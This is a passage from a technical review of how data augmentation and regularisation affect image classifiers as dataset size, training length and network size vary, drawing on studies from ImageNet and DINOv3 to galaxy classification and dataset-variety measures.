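The same study can be roughly compared with results on a smaller dataset. On CIFAR-10, random cropping raised a small Inception network's accuracy from 85.75% to 89.31%, removing 25% of its errors, while augmentation on ImageNet removed 33%. The networks differed, and the augmentation probably did too. The paper lists changes to brightness, saturation, hue and contrast among the common methods, so the 13-point gain on ImageNet may not come from cropping and flipping alone. That gain is also the difference between two single results, with no spread reported. But in Hernández-García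 and König's short ImageNet runs, described earlier, flips and small shifts alone added 7.3 and 8.5 points, which suggests that basic augmentation provides a large part of the benefit.

### Basic and added augmentation

The large gain and the small ones answer different questions. Let $A_0$ be test accuracy without augmentation, $A_b$ the accuracy with basic augmentation, and $A_{b+a}$ the accuracy with basic and added augmentation. The total benefit is

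$$A_{b+a}-A_0=(A_b-A_0)+(A_{b+a}-A_b).$$

The Inception runs mostly measure how much basic augmentation helps compared with none. Published ImageNet gains for mixup and RandAugment measure the benefit of adding more augmentation, because the baseline networks already trained on random crops and flips. CLOP's baseline also used at least random flips.

The second bracket tends to be smaller because different augmentations have partly overlapping effects, as mixup and random cropping did in Li and colleagues' experiments. So a gain of a few tenths of a point from adding an augmentation is weak evidence of what would happen without cropping and flipping.

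This distinction does not fully explain the contrast between ImageNet and the small datasets. The VGG networks on STL-10, Imagewoof and Imagenette also trained with random flips, and CLOP still added 5.6 to 20.7 points. The results are therefore still consistent with a narrower conjecture, that ImageNet reduces the value of added augmentation.

Even the narrower version has exceptions. In *DeiT III*, Touvron, Cord and Jégou (2022) trained a base-sized vision transformer on ImageNet to 81.4% accuracy with a recipe that already included mixup, CutMix (which pastes part of one image into another) and mild colour changes. They then also applied greyscale, blurring or solarisation (which distorts the colours strongly) to each image, choosing one of the three at random. Accuracy rose to 83.1%, removing 9% of the errors. Greyscale alone lowered accuracy to 81.0%, so the choice of augmentation mattered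 as well as the amount.

The strength of basic augmentation matters too. When Touvron and colleagues replaced the usual ImageNet crop with a milder one that keeps most of the image, a small vision transformer lost 0.9 points on ImageNet, although the milder crop worked better on a dataset ten times as large. But small crops sometimes miss the object. A crop from a photograph of a zebra may contain only grass but keep the label "zebra".

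### Mixup in longer runs

Mixup's gain on ImageNet grew when training lasted longer. The table gives the test accuracies, in per cent, that Zhang and colleagues reported. The ResNeXt-101 is the smaller of the two versions they tried.

| Network | Plain, 90 epochs | Plain, 200 epochs | Mixup, 90 epochs | Mixup, 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.5 | 76.4 | 76.7 | 77.9 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.9 | 78.0 | 78.5 | 79.2 |
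| ResNeXt-101 | 78.8 | 78.7 | 79.3 | 79.9 |

Training for 200 epochs instead of 90 changed the plain networks' accuracy by no more than 0.1 points but improved the mixup networks by 0.6 to 1.2 points. Apparently, the plain networks had learned what they could from the images by epoch 90, while blended images gave the mixup networks more to learn after that. The plain 90-epoch figures for the two ResNets come from an earlier publication, so small differences in setup could affect the measured gains from mixup at 90 epochs, but not at 200.

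Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger networks and longer runs benefit most from mixup. The effect of network size is less clear than the effect of training length, since ResNet-50 gained least at 90 epochs but most at 200.

Longer training does not completely close the gap between ImageNet and small datasets. After 200 epochs of training, mixup removed about 6% of the errors on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, after the same number of epochs, it removed 18% for a ResNet-18, but only 10% and 12% for two stronger networks. Some of the apparent difference between datasets therefore depends on the network used on the small dataset.

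### Crop strength and repeated passes

*You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop* (Chou, 2026) varied both the strength of cropping and the training budget. It trained 522 small vision transformers, most of them for 30 to 300 epochs on ImageNet. Each random crop covers between a set minimum and 100% of the image's area, so a lower minimum makes the augmentation stronger.

The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs with PyTorch's version of the crop. The last column is the accuracy with the mildest crop minus the accuracy with the strongest, in percentage points.

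| Epochs | Smallest crop 2.5% | Smallest crop 10% | Smallest crop 25% | 25% minus 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 67.08 | 68.26 | 69.67 | +2.59 |
| 60 | 74.35 | 74.86 | 75.55 | +1.20 |
| 90 | 76.81 | 77.21 | 77.16 | +0.35 |
| 150 | 78.58 | 78.75 | 78.43 | −0.15 |
| 300 | 79.80 | 79.62 | 78.86 | −0.94 |

The mild crop was better by 2.6 points at 30 epochs, but the strong crop was better by 0.9 points at 300. Both differences are far larger than the spread between runs. The dataset was the same in both cases, so whether ImageNet needs stronger augmentation depends on how long the model is trained.

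Augmentation probably helps more in longer runs because the network has more time to exhaust what it can learn from the original photographs. In a short run, it still has much to learn from the whole photographs, and small crops make them harder to recognise. In a 300-epoch run, it sees every photograph 300 times, and varied crops keep the repeats from becoming too similar. Long training therefore makes ImageNet behave more like a small dataset. Chou suggests, without testing the idea, that strong augmentation delays memorisation and that the best strength delays it until about the end of training. On this account, delaying it further would leave the network underfitted.

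The longer runs also made more weight updates, so the experiment does not separate the effect of repeating images from the effect of training longer. Heavily cropped images could take more updates to learn even if none repeated. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could train for the same number of steps on a much larger dataset and check whether strong crops still work better.

Even a minimum of 25% was too strong for the shortest runs. Chou also tried crops that were rarely small and kept about 85% of the image on average. These reached 70.66% after 30 epochs, a point above the table's best result for that length. After 300 epochs, the same setting reached 77.44%, 2.4 points below the best. Across the experiments, the smallest 5% or so of the crops largely determined the augmentation's effective strength.

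Results with a second optimiser, Scion, partly agreed. At 30 epochs, a minimum crop of 25% beat the common default of 5% by 1.15 points. At 300 epochs, a minimum of 2.5% beat 5% by 0.13 points, which is within the spread. Chou did not report Scion runs with mild crops at 300 epochs, so the Scion results confirm that short training favours mild crops but are weak evidence that long training favours aggressive ones. All the main runs used one type of network, a small transformer, and included mixup and RandAugment. They therefore show how much cropping that network needs alongside other augmentation, but did not test whether it could do without augmentation altogether.

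At 90 epochs, changing the minimum from 2.5% to 25% moved average accuracy by only about half a point. Bertoin and Rachelson's ImageNet networks, and the mixup networks with the smallest gains, also trained for 90 epochs. If those networks behaved like Chou's transformers, their ImageNet accuracy was not very sensitive to augmentation strength at that training length.

Software differences can also outweigh such small gains. PyTorch picks the crop's area uniformly, as the original description specifies. TensorFlow picks its height uniformly instead. For a fixed shape, the area A grows with the square of the height, so the probability density of A is proportional to

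$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{A}},$$

and small crops come up too often. With a minimum of 5% and 90 epochs, this lowered accuracy from 76.92% to 76.25%. The difference of 0.7 points is more than three times mixup's 90-epoch gain for ResNet-50, so a small gain means little if the two networks came from different software.

### Replacing repeats with synthetic images

If repetition is the problem, an image generator could supply new pictures instead. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?* with ResNets trained on ImageNet for 16 epochs. After two epochs, they selected the images the network was learning slowly, about 65% of the dataset. They then enlarged the training set with either exact copies or synthetic variations of those images.

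Only these two versions allow a fair comparison, because both have the same number of images and therefore the same number of training steps. Synthetic variations raised accuracy from 68.86% to 69.28% for a ResNet-18 and from 74.04% to 74.77% for a ResNet-50. The original dataset gave 67.23% and 73.24%, but networks trained on it took far fewer steps, so comparing against it would overstate the benefit of synthetic images.

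New pictures thus helped a little more than repeats, even in very short training runs. But the generator, Stable Diffusion, was trained on far more images than ImageNet contains. Its pictures may include outside information that cropping or mixup cannot supply, so the gain cannot be credited to augmentation alone.

### Classes that lose accuracy

The results so far are averages over 1,000 classes. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, argue that regularisers can improve the average while lowering accuracy on some classes. Their most striking example is a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then used on iNaturalist, a large collection of wildlife photographs. Adding random crops to the pretraining lowered its accuracy on one class from 70% to 30%. This is an extreme case among thousands of classes, but a better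 average would not help a user who cares about that species.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, measured how cropping affects individual ImageNet classes. They trained ResNet-50s for 88 epochs at ten crop strengths, with ten runs for each. The default crop, which keeps at least 8% of the image, averaged 76.79% accuracy, compared with 74.65% for a mild crop that keeps at least 60%. But on the 50 classes that strong cropping hurt most, the default crop scored 53.93% and the mild crop 59.11%. Those classes make up only 5% of ImageNet, so their five-point loss barely lowers the average.

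Some of this loss is an artefact of the labels. ImageNet gives each image one label, even if it shows several objects or fits two classes. For example, ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and cropping mainly changes which of the two the network predicts. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the evaluation with corrected labels, which accept any class that fits the image. The loss on the 50 classes shrank from about five points to one. The number of classes that lost more than four points fell from 83 to 37, and none lost more than 11.

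For the class "barn spider", the best crop setting depended on the labels. With the original labels, accuracy was 63% using a minimum crop of 70% and 47% using the default. With the corrected labels, the default crop gave the best result.

Other losses are real mistakes. Among the most affected non-animal classes, about 53% of the confusions were between similar things, such as frying pans and woks. Another 21% were between objects that often appear together, such as academic gowns and mortarboards, and 16% were between classes that mean nearly the same thing. The remaining 10% were between unrelated things, such as bath towels and pillows.

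Cropping can cause such mistakes by making one class look like another. A small crop from a photograph of a car may show only a wheel, but its label is still "car". After enough of these crops, the network starts to label pictures of wheels as cars, so cropping the "car" images lowers accuracy on the "wheel" class.

This explains why an obvious remedy failed when Kirichenko and colleagues repeated it. The remedy, from Balestriero and colleagues, switches off random cropping for the classes it hurts. In the example, car images would still be cropped but wheel images would not, so a close-up of a wheel would be even more likely to carry the label "car".

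Kirichenko and colleagues instead changed the crop strength for the classes that the network had begun to predict too often. For each class, they chose the strength that minimised the sum of two errors: images of other classes mistaken for this class, and images of this class that the network missed. The table compares the average accuracies in per cent.

| Cropping | All classes | 50 most affected classes | Other 950 classes |
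|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum 8% for every class | 76.79 | 53.93 | 77.99 |
| Minimum 60% for every class | 74.65 | 59.11 | 75.47 |
| No random crops for the affected classes | 76.11 | 43.02 | 77.85 |
| Adjusted for 50 classes predicted too often | 76.68 | 56.34 | 77.75 |

The new method recovered nearly half of the accuracy lost on the affected classes and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.1 points. Adjusting ten classes recovered about one point. In a small vision transformer, adjusting ten classes raised accuracy on the affected classes from 52.28% to 55.49%.

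These gains may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers used the same validation images to choose the crop strengths and to measure the result. Each class has only 50 of those images, so picking the 50 classes with the largest losses out of 1,000 also somewhat exaggerates the original problem. The method also takes a lot of compute, because it requires training networks at several crop strengths first. As a check that needs less compute, Kirichenko and colleagues recommend training one additional network with milder augmentation and comparing the two class by class, including how often each network wrongly predicts each class.

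## Does augmentation stop helping once a dataset is large enough?

The dataset size at which augmentation stops helping depends on the network. On a dataset of 14 million images, adding augmentation made small networks less accurate but made larger ones more accurate if they trained for long enough. Some image models from 2025 still use strong augmentation, although they train on billions of images.

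### Added augmentation on 14 million images

In *How to train your ViT?*, Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) compared ImageNet-1k with ImageNet-21k, the larger collection it comes from, with about 14 million images in some 21,000 classes. They trained vision transformers of four sizes: ViT-Ti (5.8 million weights), ViT-S (22 million), ViT-B (86 million) and ViT-L (307 million). They also trained three hybrids, in which a ResNet processes the image before the transformer.

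Each network was trained under 28 settings, which combined seven levels of RandAugment and mixup with two strengths of weight decay, with or without 10% dropout and stochastic depth together. Every setting included random cropping and flipping, so the experiment measures the value of adding more augmentation to these two. It cannot show whether 14 million images would make cropping and flipping unnecessary.

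ImageNet-21k is about ten times as large as ImageNet-1k, so 30 epochs on it take about as much computation as 300 epochs on ImageNet-1k. Steiner and colleagues measured accuracy on held-out images from the same dataset.

| Training | Images processed | Effect of added augmentation and regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k, 300 epochs | about 0.4 billion | Almost every setting helped |
| ImageNet-21k, 30 epochs | about 0.4 billion | Almost every setting hurt, except in the largest networks |
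| ImageNet-21k, 300 epochs | about 4 billion | Augmentation helped more of the networks but still hurt the smaller ones |

With equal computation, a network sees each ImageNet-21k image 30 times, compared with 300 times for each ImageNet-1k image. Augmentation hurt performance in those ImageNet-21k runs, which fits the explanation that networks overfit less when they see more new images and fewer repeats. It also fits Chou's finding that mild crops work better in short training runs on ImageNet-1k.

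However, the number of passes is only part of the explanation. With 300 passes over either dataset, small networks gained from augmentation on ImageNet-1k and lost from it on ImageNet-21k. A small network probably cannot learn everything in 14 million undistorted images, so distorting them only makes its task harder. But ImageNet-21k also has 21 times as many classes, which alone could make small networks underfit.

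Augmentation and regularisation can still help substantially on a large dataset if the network is large enough. Steiner and colleagues trained a ViT-B with 32 × 32 pixel patches on the 14 million images of ImageNet-21k, presumably for 300 epochs. It reached 41.6% without added augmentation or regularisation and 47.7% with the best setting, which removed a tenth of the errors. A heavier setting reached only 43.5%, so the size of the gain depended on choosing the right strength.

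Dropout and stochastic depth were less useful than augmentation. They mainly helped larger networks in long training runs, and on ImageNet-21k they lowered the accuracy of all but the largest.

Large networks can also memorise images from ImageNet-21k, even though it has 14 million of them. Steiner and colleagues had set aside 1% of the ImageNet-1k training images to choose between models, but those images are also in ImageNet-21k. After long training on ImageNet-21k, such as 300 epochs for a ViT-L, large networks had memorised so much that their scores on this 1% no longer predicted their test accuracy well. The researchers had to choose models using ImageNetV2, a separately collected test set.

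### Can augmentation replace ten times as much data?

Steiner and colleagues report that well-chosen augmentation and regularisation can improve accuracy about as much as training on ten times more data. Their best networks trained on ImageNet-1k did about as well as the same networks trained on ImageNet-21k without added augmentation or regularisation. Extra data may still help when augmentation is in use.

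The table gives ImageNet-1k test accuracy in per cent for networks with 16-pixel patches, with the best setting for each network and dataset. The networks trained on ImageNet-21k were then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k.

| Network | ImageNet-1k, 300 epochs | ImageNet-21k, 30 epochs | ImageNet-21k, 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Ti | 72.59 | 68.89 | 73.75 |
| ViT-S | 79.00 | 76.04 | 80.46 |
| ViT-B | 79.84 | 80.42 | 83.96 |
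| ViT-L | 75.72 | 82.05 | 83.98 |

With equal computation, the two smaller networks scored three to four points higher after many augmented passes over ImageNet-1k than after a few passes over ImageNet-21k. ViT-B scored about the same either way. ViT-L scored more than six points lower when trained on ImageNet-1k, where it also fell behind ViT-B. None of the 28 settings compensated for the smaller number of images in the largest network, so the tenfold figure depends heavily on network size.

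The answer also depends on the test. On a set of everyday photograph tasks, such as recognising flowers and pets, every network did better after 30 epochs on ImageNet-21k than after 300 on ImageNet-1k. Even ViT-Ti, which had lost 3.7 points on ImageNet itself, improved from 85.7% to 87.1%. Testing on ImageNet-1k's own images favours a network trained on ImageNet-1k. Steiner and colleagues write that the larger dataset was better across all three groups of tasks they tried. In their detailed results, however, five of the nine networks did slightly worse on average at tasks such as counting objects and judging distances after training on the larger dataset.

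Networks trained on ImageNet-21k for 300 epochs, with the best augmentation and regularisation, matched or beat earlier networks trained without them on JFT-300M, a private Google dataset of about 300 million images. ViT-B reached 85.5%, compared with 84.2% for the JFT version. ViT-L reached 87.1%, the same as its JFT counterpart, but only when ImageNetV2 was used to choose the model. It reached 85.6% when the model was chosen in the usual way.

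Steiner and colleagues found that better augmentation can substitute for more images, but that a network needs roughly the same amount of computation to reach a given accuracy either way. They warn that this substitution cannot work for arbitrarily small datasets. In an experiment they cite, a ResNet-50 trained on a tenth of ImageNet-1k improved with heavy augmentation but remained less accurate than one trained on the full dataset.

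### Training without labels on up to 142 million images

Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024), in *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, tested still larger datasets, but used DINOv2, a self-supervised method that learns from images without labels. A "student" network learns to produce the same output from one crop of an image as a "teacher" network produces from another crop of the same image. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The student also learns to match the teacher's output for patches hidden from the student.

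In self-supervised training, augmentation also helps the model learn which differences matter. A classifier learns this from labels, but DINOv2 has to learn it from pairs of views. If the two views differ in colour, the student learns to ignore colour. If they share colours, it may match them by colour alone and learn little about the objects. Earlier self-supervised methods depended heavily on augmentations like colour changes. On ImageNet-1k, SimCLR lost 27.6 points of accuracy and BYOL lost 13.1 when trained with only crops and resizing.

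To separate this job from the usual one of enlarging the dataset, Moutakanni and colleagues compared four settings:

- "Original" changes each crop independently, with random colour changes, greyscale, blurring, flips and solarisation.
- "Shared" applies the same random changes to every crop of an image, so the network still sees many versions of each picture but does not have to match differently coloured views.
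- "Crop + Resize" uses only crops of random size and shape, resized to a fixed square.
- "Crop" cuts out regions without changing their scale or shape.

They trained a ViT-L separately on ImageNet-1k, the full ImageNet collection and LVD-142M, a selection of 142 million images. To measure what each network had learned, they froze it and trained a linear layer on top to classify ImageNet images. "Shared" trailed "Original" by 1.3 points with ImageNet-1k, 1.0 with the full collection and 0.4 with LVD-142M. Making the views differ in colour therefore helped but was not essential, and it mattered less with more data.

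Removing the changes altogether lowered accuracy more on the small dataset. After training on ImageNet-1k, "Crop + Resize" reached 78.7%, while "Original" and "Shared" were both well above 80%. After training on LVD-142M, all four settings scored within about a point of one another on ImageNet. The table gives accuracies in per cent after training on LVD-142M, with and without the hidden-patch task. iNaturalist is the collection of wildlife photographs mentioned earlier.

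| Setting | ImageNet | iNaturalist | ImageNet, no hidden patches | iNaturalist, no hidden patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.4 | 73.6 | 84.0 | 74.7 |
| Shared | 84.0 | 73.6 | 82.6 | 74.1 |
| Crop + Resize | 83.5 | 71.1 | 82.6 | 71.3 |
| Crop | 83.4 | 71.4 | 82.1 | 69.8 |

On iNaturalist, dropping the colour changes and flips still lowered the score by more than two points with 142 million images. Without the hidden-patch task, the difference between "Original" and "Crop" grew to 4.9 points. Hiding patches is itself a form of augmentation, and it apparently made up for some of the effect of the missing ones. Cropping also remained in every setting, so the title's claim is about augmentations designed for photographs, not augmentation in general.

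Larger networks benefited more from augmentation. On ImageNet, the gap between "Original" and the better of the two crop-only settings was 0.6 points for both ViT-S and ViT-B, 1.1 for ViT-L and 1.5 for ViT-H, the largest. This agrees with Steiner and colleagues' results for supervised training.

The effect of dataset size is harder to isolate, because the training settings changed with it. The ImageNet-1k networks trained for 125,000 steps, or about 200 passes through the data. Those on the larger datasets trained for 625,000 steps, or around ten passes through LVD-142M. Learning rate, weight decay and other settings also differed. With the settings meant for large datasets, "Crop + Resize" reached only 49.6% on ImageNet-1k instead of 78.7%. Changing the learning rate alone raised it to 74.2%. Using the large-dataset settings throughout would have made augmentation seem indispensable on ImageNet-1k.

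Longer training lowered the crop-only networks' accuracy on ImageNet-1k, a drop that Moutakanni and colleagues attribute to overfitting. On the larger datasets, it raised their accuracy and brought them closer to "Original". Repeating images many times can lower accuracy even with full augmentation. In *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation*, a network trained on ImageNet-1k with iBOT, a related method, averaged 67.4% over 24 classification tasks after processing 100 million images, but 66.3% after 400 million, or about 312 passes through the dataset.

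Some tasks do better without the usual changes. After training on the full ImageNet collection, "Crop" scored higher than "Original" on satellite images of fire risk (60.9% against 59.0%) and on traffic signs (85.1% against 80.3%), but 3.2 points lower on company logos. Ignoring colour and direction makes traffic signs harder to read, but this does not fully explain the gap, because "Crop + Resize" also leaves colour and direction alone and reached only 76.3% on traffic signs.

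### A saturation point for galaxy classifiers?

For ordinary supervised training, Butterworth and Spindler's galaxy experiment varies dataset size more cleanly. Augmentation mattered less as their training set grew from about 18,000 to 180,000 images, out of 230,000 in total. They conclude that any network of fixed size saturates once the data fill its capacity, after which neither more images nor augmentation can improve it.

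They trained EfficientNet-B0, which has 5.3 million weights, with six kinds of augmentation at four dataset sizes, giving 24 configurations. The baseline, "None", used only a random crop near the centre of the image. The others added flips, rotations, or zooming and stretching, and "Original" combined rotation, horizontal flips, zooming and stretching. The baseline therefore included some augmentation, as in Steiner and colleagues' study, and every network also used dropout, another regulariser.

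Training stopped once the validation loss had not improved for eight epochs, so the training times show how long each network kept learning. The table gives them in hours and minutes.

| Augmentation | 10% of images | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0:13 | 0:36 | 1:14 | 2:51 |
| Flips | 0:32 | 1:13 | 2:30 | 4:44 |
| Rotation and flip | 0:45 | 1:28 | 2:45 | 6:47 |
| Original | 0:56 | 1:59 | 2:23 | 7:42 |

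An epoch took about the same time with any augmentation, so nearly all of the difference in total training time comes from the number of epochs. On the full dataset, dividing the total time by the time per epoch gives about 26 epochs for "None" and 67 for "Original". Augmentation kept the network improving for longer, as it did in Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments. But on the full dataset the extra hours of training often added little accuracy, and flips alone usually did about as well as the slower options.

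Accuracy on some questions, such as whether a galaxy has spiral arms and how rounded it is, barely changed when the training set grew from 50% to 100% of the data, which is evidence of saturation. Accuracy on others, including the number of spiral arms and whether galaxies are merging, was still rising. The amount of training data for each question does not explain this pattern, since accuracy on the merging question had not levelled off even though volunteers had answered it for every galaxy.

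The plateau doesn't show that the network has reached its capacity, because Butterworth and Spindler trained only one size of network. Accuracy can also level off because the labels are unreliable. They come from volunteers, who often disagree about faint features, and no network can perfectly predict an arbitrary majority vote. The plateau was more common among galaxies on which at least 80% of volunteers agreed, which counts against this explanation. But those galaxies are also the easiest to classify, so the networks may have had little accuracy left to gain.

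Some of the plateaus may also be noise. For the question of how tightly the spiral arms wind, the test set had only 236 clear-cut galaxies. At 90% accuracy, sampling alone gives a test set of that size a standard error of about two percentage points, which is as large as many of the differences being compared.

Training a larger network on the same images would directly test whether capacity was the limit, because accuracy would improve if it was and level off at the same point if the labels or images were the limit instead. Butterworth and Spindler cite a 2024 study by Mike Walmsley and colleagues in which larger networks did better than smaller ones on 842,000 galaxy images. This supports the idea that small networks run out of capacity on large datasets, but not that Butterworth and Spindler's network had done so with 180,000 images. Their own results are good evidence that augmentation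 has diminishing returns for one small network, but weak evidence about why. If capacity is the reason, a larger network should start to benefit from augmentation again, as the larger transformers did on ImageNet-21k.

### Augmentation in the large image models of 2025

Most of the largest image models now learn from captions or unlabelled images instead of class labels. CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, learned to match 400 million images with their captions, and its only augmentation was a random square crop. This suggested that augmentation might now be useful mainly for small datasets. Later models trained on far more images, but their designers disagreed on whether to use so little augmentation.

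Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Encoder*, started from a CLIP-style recipe and improved it one step at a time, using 2.3 billion captioned images. In one step, adding heavy random cropping, changes to brightness and saturation, and horizontal flips raised average accuracy on six test sets by 0.7 points. More than half of that gain came from a 2.4-point rise on ObjectNet, a set of objects photographed in unusual positions and places. Bolya and colleagues conclude that augmentation is still important with billions of images, especially for unlikely scenes.

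They crop images because this removes some of what the caption mentions, which pushes the network to use the whole caption, and they vary brightness to help with dark photographs and documents. These changes help more by preparing the network for unfamiliar images than by preventing memorisation, so their benefits need not disappear as the dataset grows. However, the gain was measured at only one point in a series of changes to the training recipe, and it might differ in another recipe.

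Google's *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach to captions. The team trained a network on a collection of 10 billion images and, in the last fifth of training, added self-supervised tasks similar to DINOv2's. They used augmented views only for those tasks. The network continued to learn from captions using the original images, because augmentation might weaken the match between picture and text. For example, a crop that removes the dog from a picture captioned "a dog on a beach" makes the caption partly wrong. Bolya and colleagues treat the same mismatch as useful for training, and neither group reports an experiment that would settle the disagreement.

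DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, learns without captions and still relies on cropping. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 6.7 billion weights on a mixture built around 1.7 billion images, taking two large and eight small crops of each image. They also used stochastic depth at a rate of 40%, four times the maximum rate in Steiner and colleagues' 28 settings. They do not report a run without stochastic depth, so its benefit at this scale is unknown, but such strong regularisation would be surprising if a dataset of this size had made overfitting irrelevant.

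The table compares how often these models reuse their images. The number of passes is the number of images processed divided by the number of distinct images.

| Model | Distinct images | Images processed | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | 10 billion | 40 billion | 4 |
| Perception Encoder, test recipe | 2.3 billion | 24 billion | about 10 |
| Perception Encoder, largest model | 5.4 billion | 86 billion | about 16 |
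| DINOv3, main training phase | at least 1.7 billion | 4.1 billion | about 2 |

Training therefore repeats images even with the largest datasets, and DINOv3 saw some of its images far more often than the average suggests. One batch in ten came entirely from ImageNet-1k. Those batches contained about 410 million images in total, equivalent to some 320 passes through that dataset. A network trained on billions of images can still see part of its data as often as a classifier does in a long ImageNet run.

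Strong cropping remains standard in self-supervised training on ImageNet-1k alone. *Growing to See* (2026) follows DINOv3's public recipe for that dataset, training for about 200 epochs with large crops covering 32% to 100% of the image and small crops covering 5% to 32%, the same ranges DINOv2 used.

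## Is it variety or the number of images that matters?

Nobody seems to have separated the effects of variety and number of images on regularisers. ImageNet has more images than its ten-class subsets, the images are more varied, and training on it takes far more steps. Experiments that fix the number of images suggest that the total matters more than how the images are divided among classes. But these experiments tested how well networks adapt to other tasks, and they did not compare training with and without augmentation.

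### What changes between Imagenette and ImageNet

A dataset with K classes and n images in each has N = Kn images in total, so changing one of these numbers always changes at least one other. From Imagenette to ImageNet, n rises by only about a third, while K grows 100-fold and N about 135-fold. Butterworth and Spindler's galaxy experiment used random samples from one dataset, which keeps K fixed and changes n and N together. To separate the effect of the number of classes from that of the total number of images, an experiment has to keep N fixed and use more classes with fewer images in each.

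Imagenette also covers only ten kinds of object, while ImageNet covers animals, tools, food, buildings and much else. Bertoin and Rachelson trained for 90 epochs on both datasets, so the number of passes cannot explain why CLOP helped so much less on ImageNet. The number of training steps still could, because ImageNet training took about 135 times as many steps if the batches were the same size.

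### Three ways to measure variety

The simplest measure is the number of classes. It is crude, because ten dog breeds count for as much as ten unrelated objects.

Variety also depends on the spread within a class. A "dog" class with photographs of twelve breeds is more varied than one with the same number of photographs of beagles only. If a dataset has a hierarchy of labels, as ImageNet does, researchers can measure this spread by counting the subclasses in each broad class.

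The Vendi score needs no labels. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted it from ecology, where a similar formula gives the effective number of species in a population. It starts from a function that rates the similarity of any two images, with 1 for identical images and 0 for wholly dissimilar ones. These ratings fill an n × n matrix S, where n is now the total number of images. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of S/n, the score is

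$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big),$$

where 0 log 0 counts as 0. The eigenvalues are never negative and add up to 1, so they behave like probabilities, and the sum with its minus sign is their entropy.

If all n images are identical, every entry of S is 1. One eigenvalue of S/n is then 1 and the rest are 0, so the entropy is 0 and the score is exp(0) = 1. If all n images are completely dissimilar, S has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Every eigenvalue of S/n is then 1/n, so the entropy is log n and the score is n. For two images with a similarity of 0.5, the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25, and the score is about 1.75.

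Copying every image a hundred times leaves the score unchanged, so the score measures variety separately from quantity. Friedman and Dieng also prove that if K classes of equal size have nothing in common and each scores v, the whole dataset scores Kv. For example, ten such classes scoring 3 each would give a total of 30.

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) places the Vendi score in a family of measures, most of which can be read as an effective number of distinct items. Scores for real datasets are much lower than the number of images. Using features from an Inception network trained on ImageNet, Friedman and Dieng found scores of 43.9 for ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 19.5 for CIFAR-10, 15.1 for a set of cat photographs and 9.0 for a set of bedroom photographs. By this measure, ImageNet is a little over twice as varied as CIFAR-10, although it has 100 times as many classes.

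The variety score depends on the similarity function. When Friedman and Dieng compared raw pixels in CIFAR-100, aquarium fish were among the most varied classes and cockroaches among the least, because cockroach pictures often share a white background. Inception features gave a different ranking. A network trained on ImageNet has learned to tell Imagewoof's ten breeds apart, so its features may give Imagewoof a higher score than another network's would. A fair comparison with Imagenette would need features learned without breed labels. Random noise can also score highly, so a high score does not guarantee useful variety.

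### Two readings of Imagenette and Imagewoof

Imagenette and Imagewoof are nearly equal in size, so comparing them comes close to a natural experiment. Batch normalisation and CLOP removed a larger share of the errors on Imagewoof's dog breeds than on Imagenette's easier classes, while dropout removed about the same share on both.

One possible explanation is that the dog photographs are less varied. Two pictures of dogs on grass have more in common than a picture of a church and one of a golf ball, so 9,000 dog photographs may contain less information than 9,000 mixed ones. The network would then overfit as if it had been trained on fewer images, and regularisers would help more. This agrees with Bertoin and Rachelson's conjecture.

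The other possible explanation is that the breeds are harder to tell apart, because some differ only in small details while background and pose vary a lot. A network can easily fit the training images using irrelevant differences in background and pose, however varied the photographs are.

The earlier shrinkage example shows why the size of the gain cannot decide between the two. There, the best shrinkage removes a share of the error equal to

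$$\frac{1}{1+n\theta^2/\sigma^2},$$

where n is again the number of measurements, θ² the strength of the signal and σ² the noise. With 500 measurements, a signal of 1 and noise of 100, the share is 17%. A signal a quarter as strong, which corresponds to a finer distinction, raises it to 44%. Keeping the signal at 1 but having only 125 independent measurements, which corresponds to less variety, also raises it to 44%. Only the product nθ² matters, so the two causes have exactly the same effect.

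Fine distinctions between classes cannot be the main reason CLOP helped so much less on ImageNet, whatever explains the difference between Imagenette and Imagewoof. ImageNet contains all ten Imagewoof breeds and many others, so it requires the same fine distinctions, yet CLOP hardly helped there. On Imagenette, where the classes are easy to tell apart, CLOP removed more than a third of the errors. The batch normalisation result is also hard to interpret because the plain VGG11 may simply have trained badly on Imagewoof.

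### Trading classes against images per class

In several studies, researchers have fixed the total number of images and varied the number of classes. To find out which images are best for pretraining, they trained a network on part of ImageNet and then measured how well it did on another task.

Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016), in *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, compared two ways of dividing each total number of images among classes. One used all 1,000 classes with fewer images in each, and the other used fewer classes with 1,000 images in each. They pretrained AlexNet on each subset and fine-tuned it to detect objects and to classify scenes. The table gives detection scores (mean average precision, out of 100) and scene accuracy in per cent.

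| Images in total | Detection, fewer classes | Detection, 1,000 classes | Scenes, fewer classes | Scenes, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 57.1 | 57.0 | 50.6 | 49.7 |
| 250,000 | 54.8 | 52.5 | 45.7 | 46.7 |
| 125,000 | 50.6 | 49.8 | 42.2 | 42.3 |

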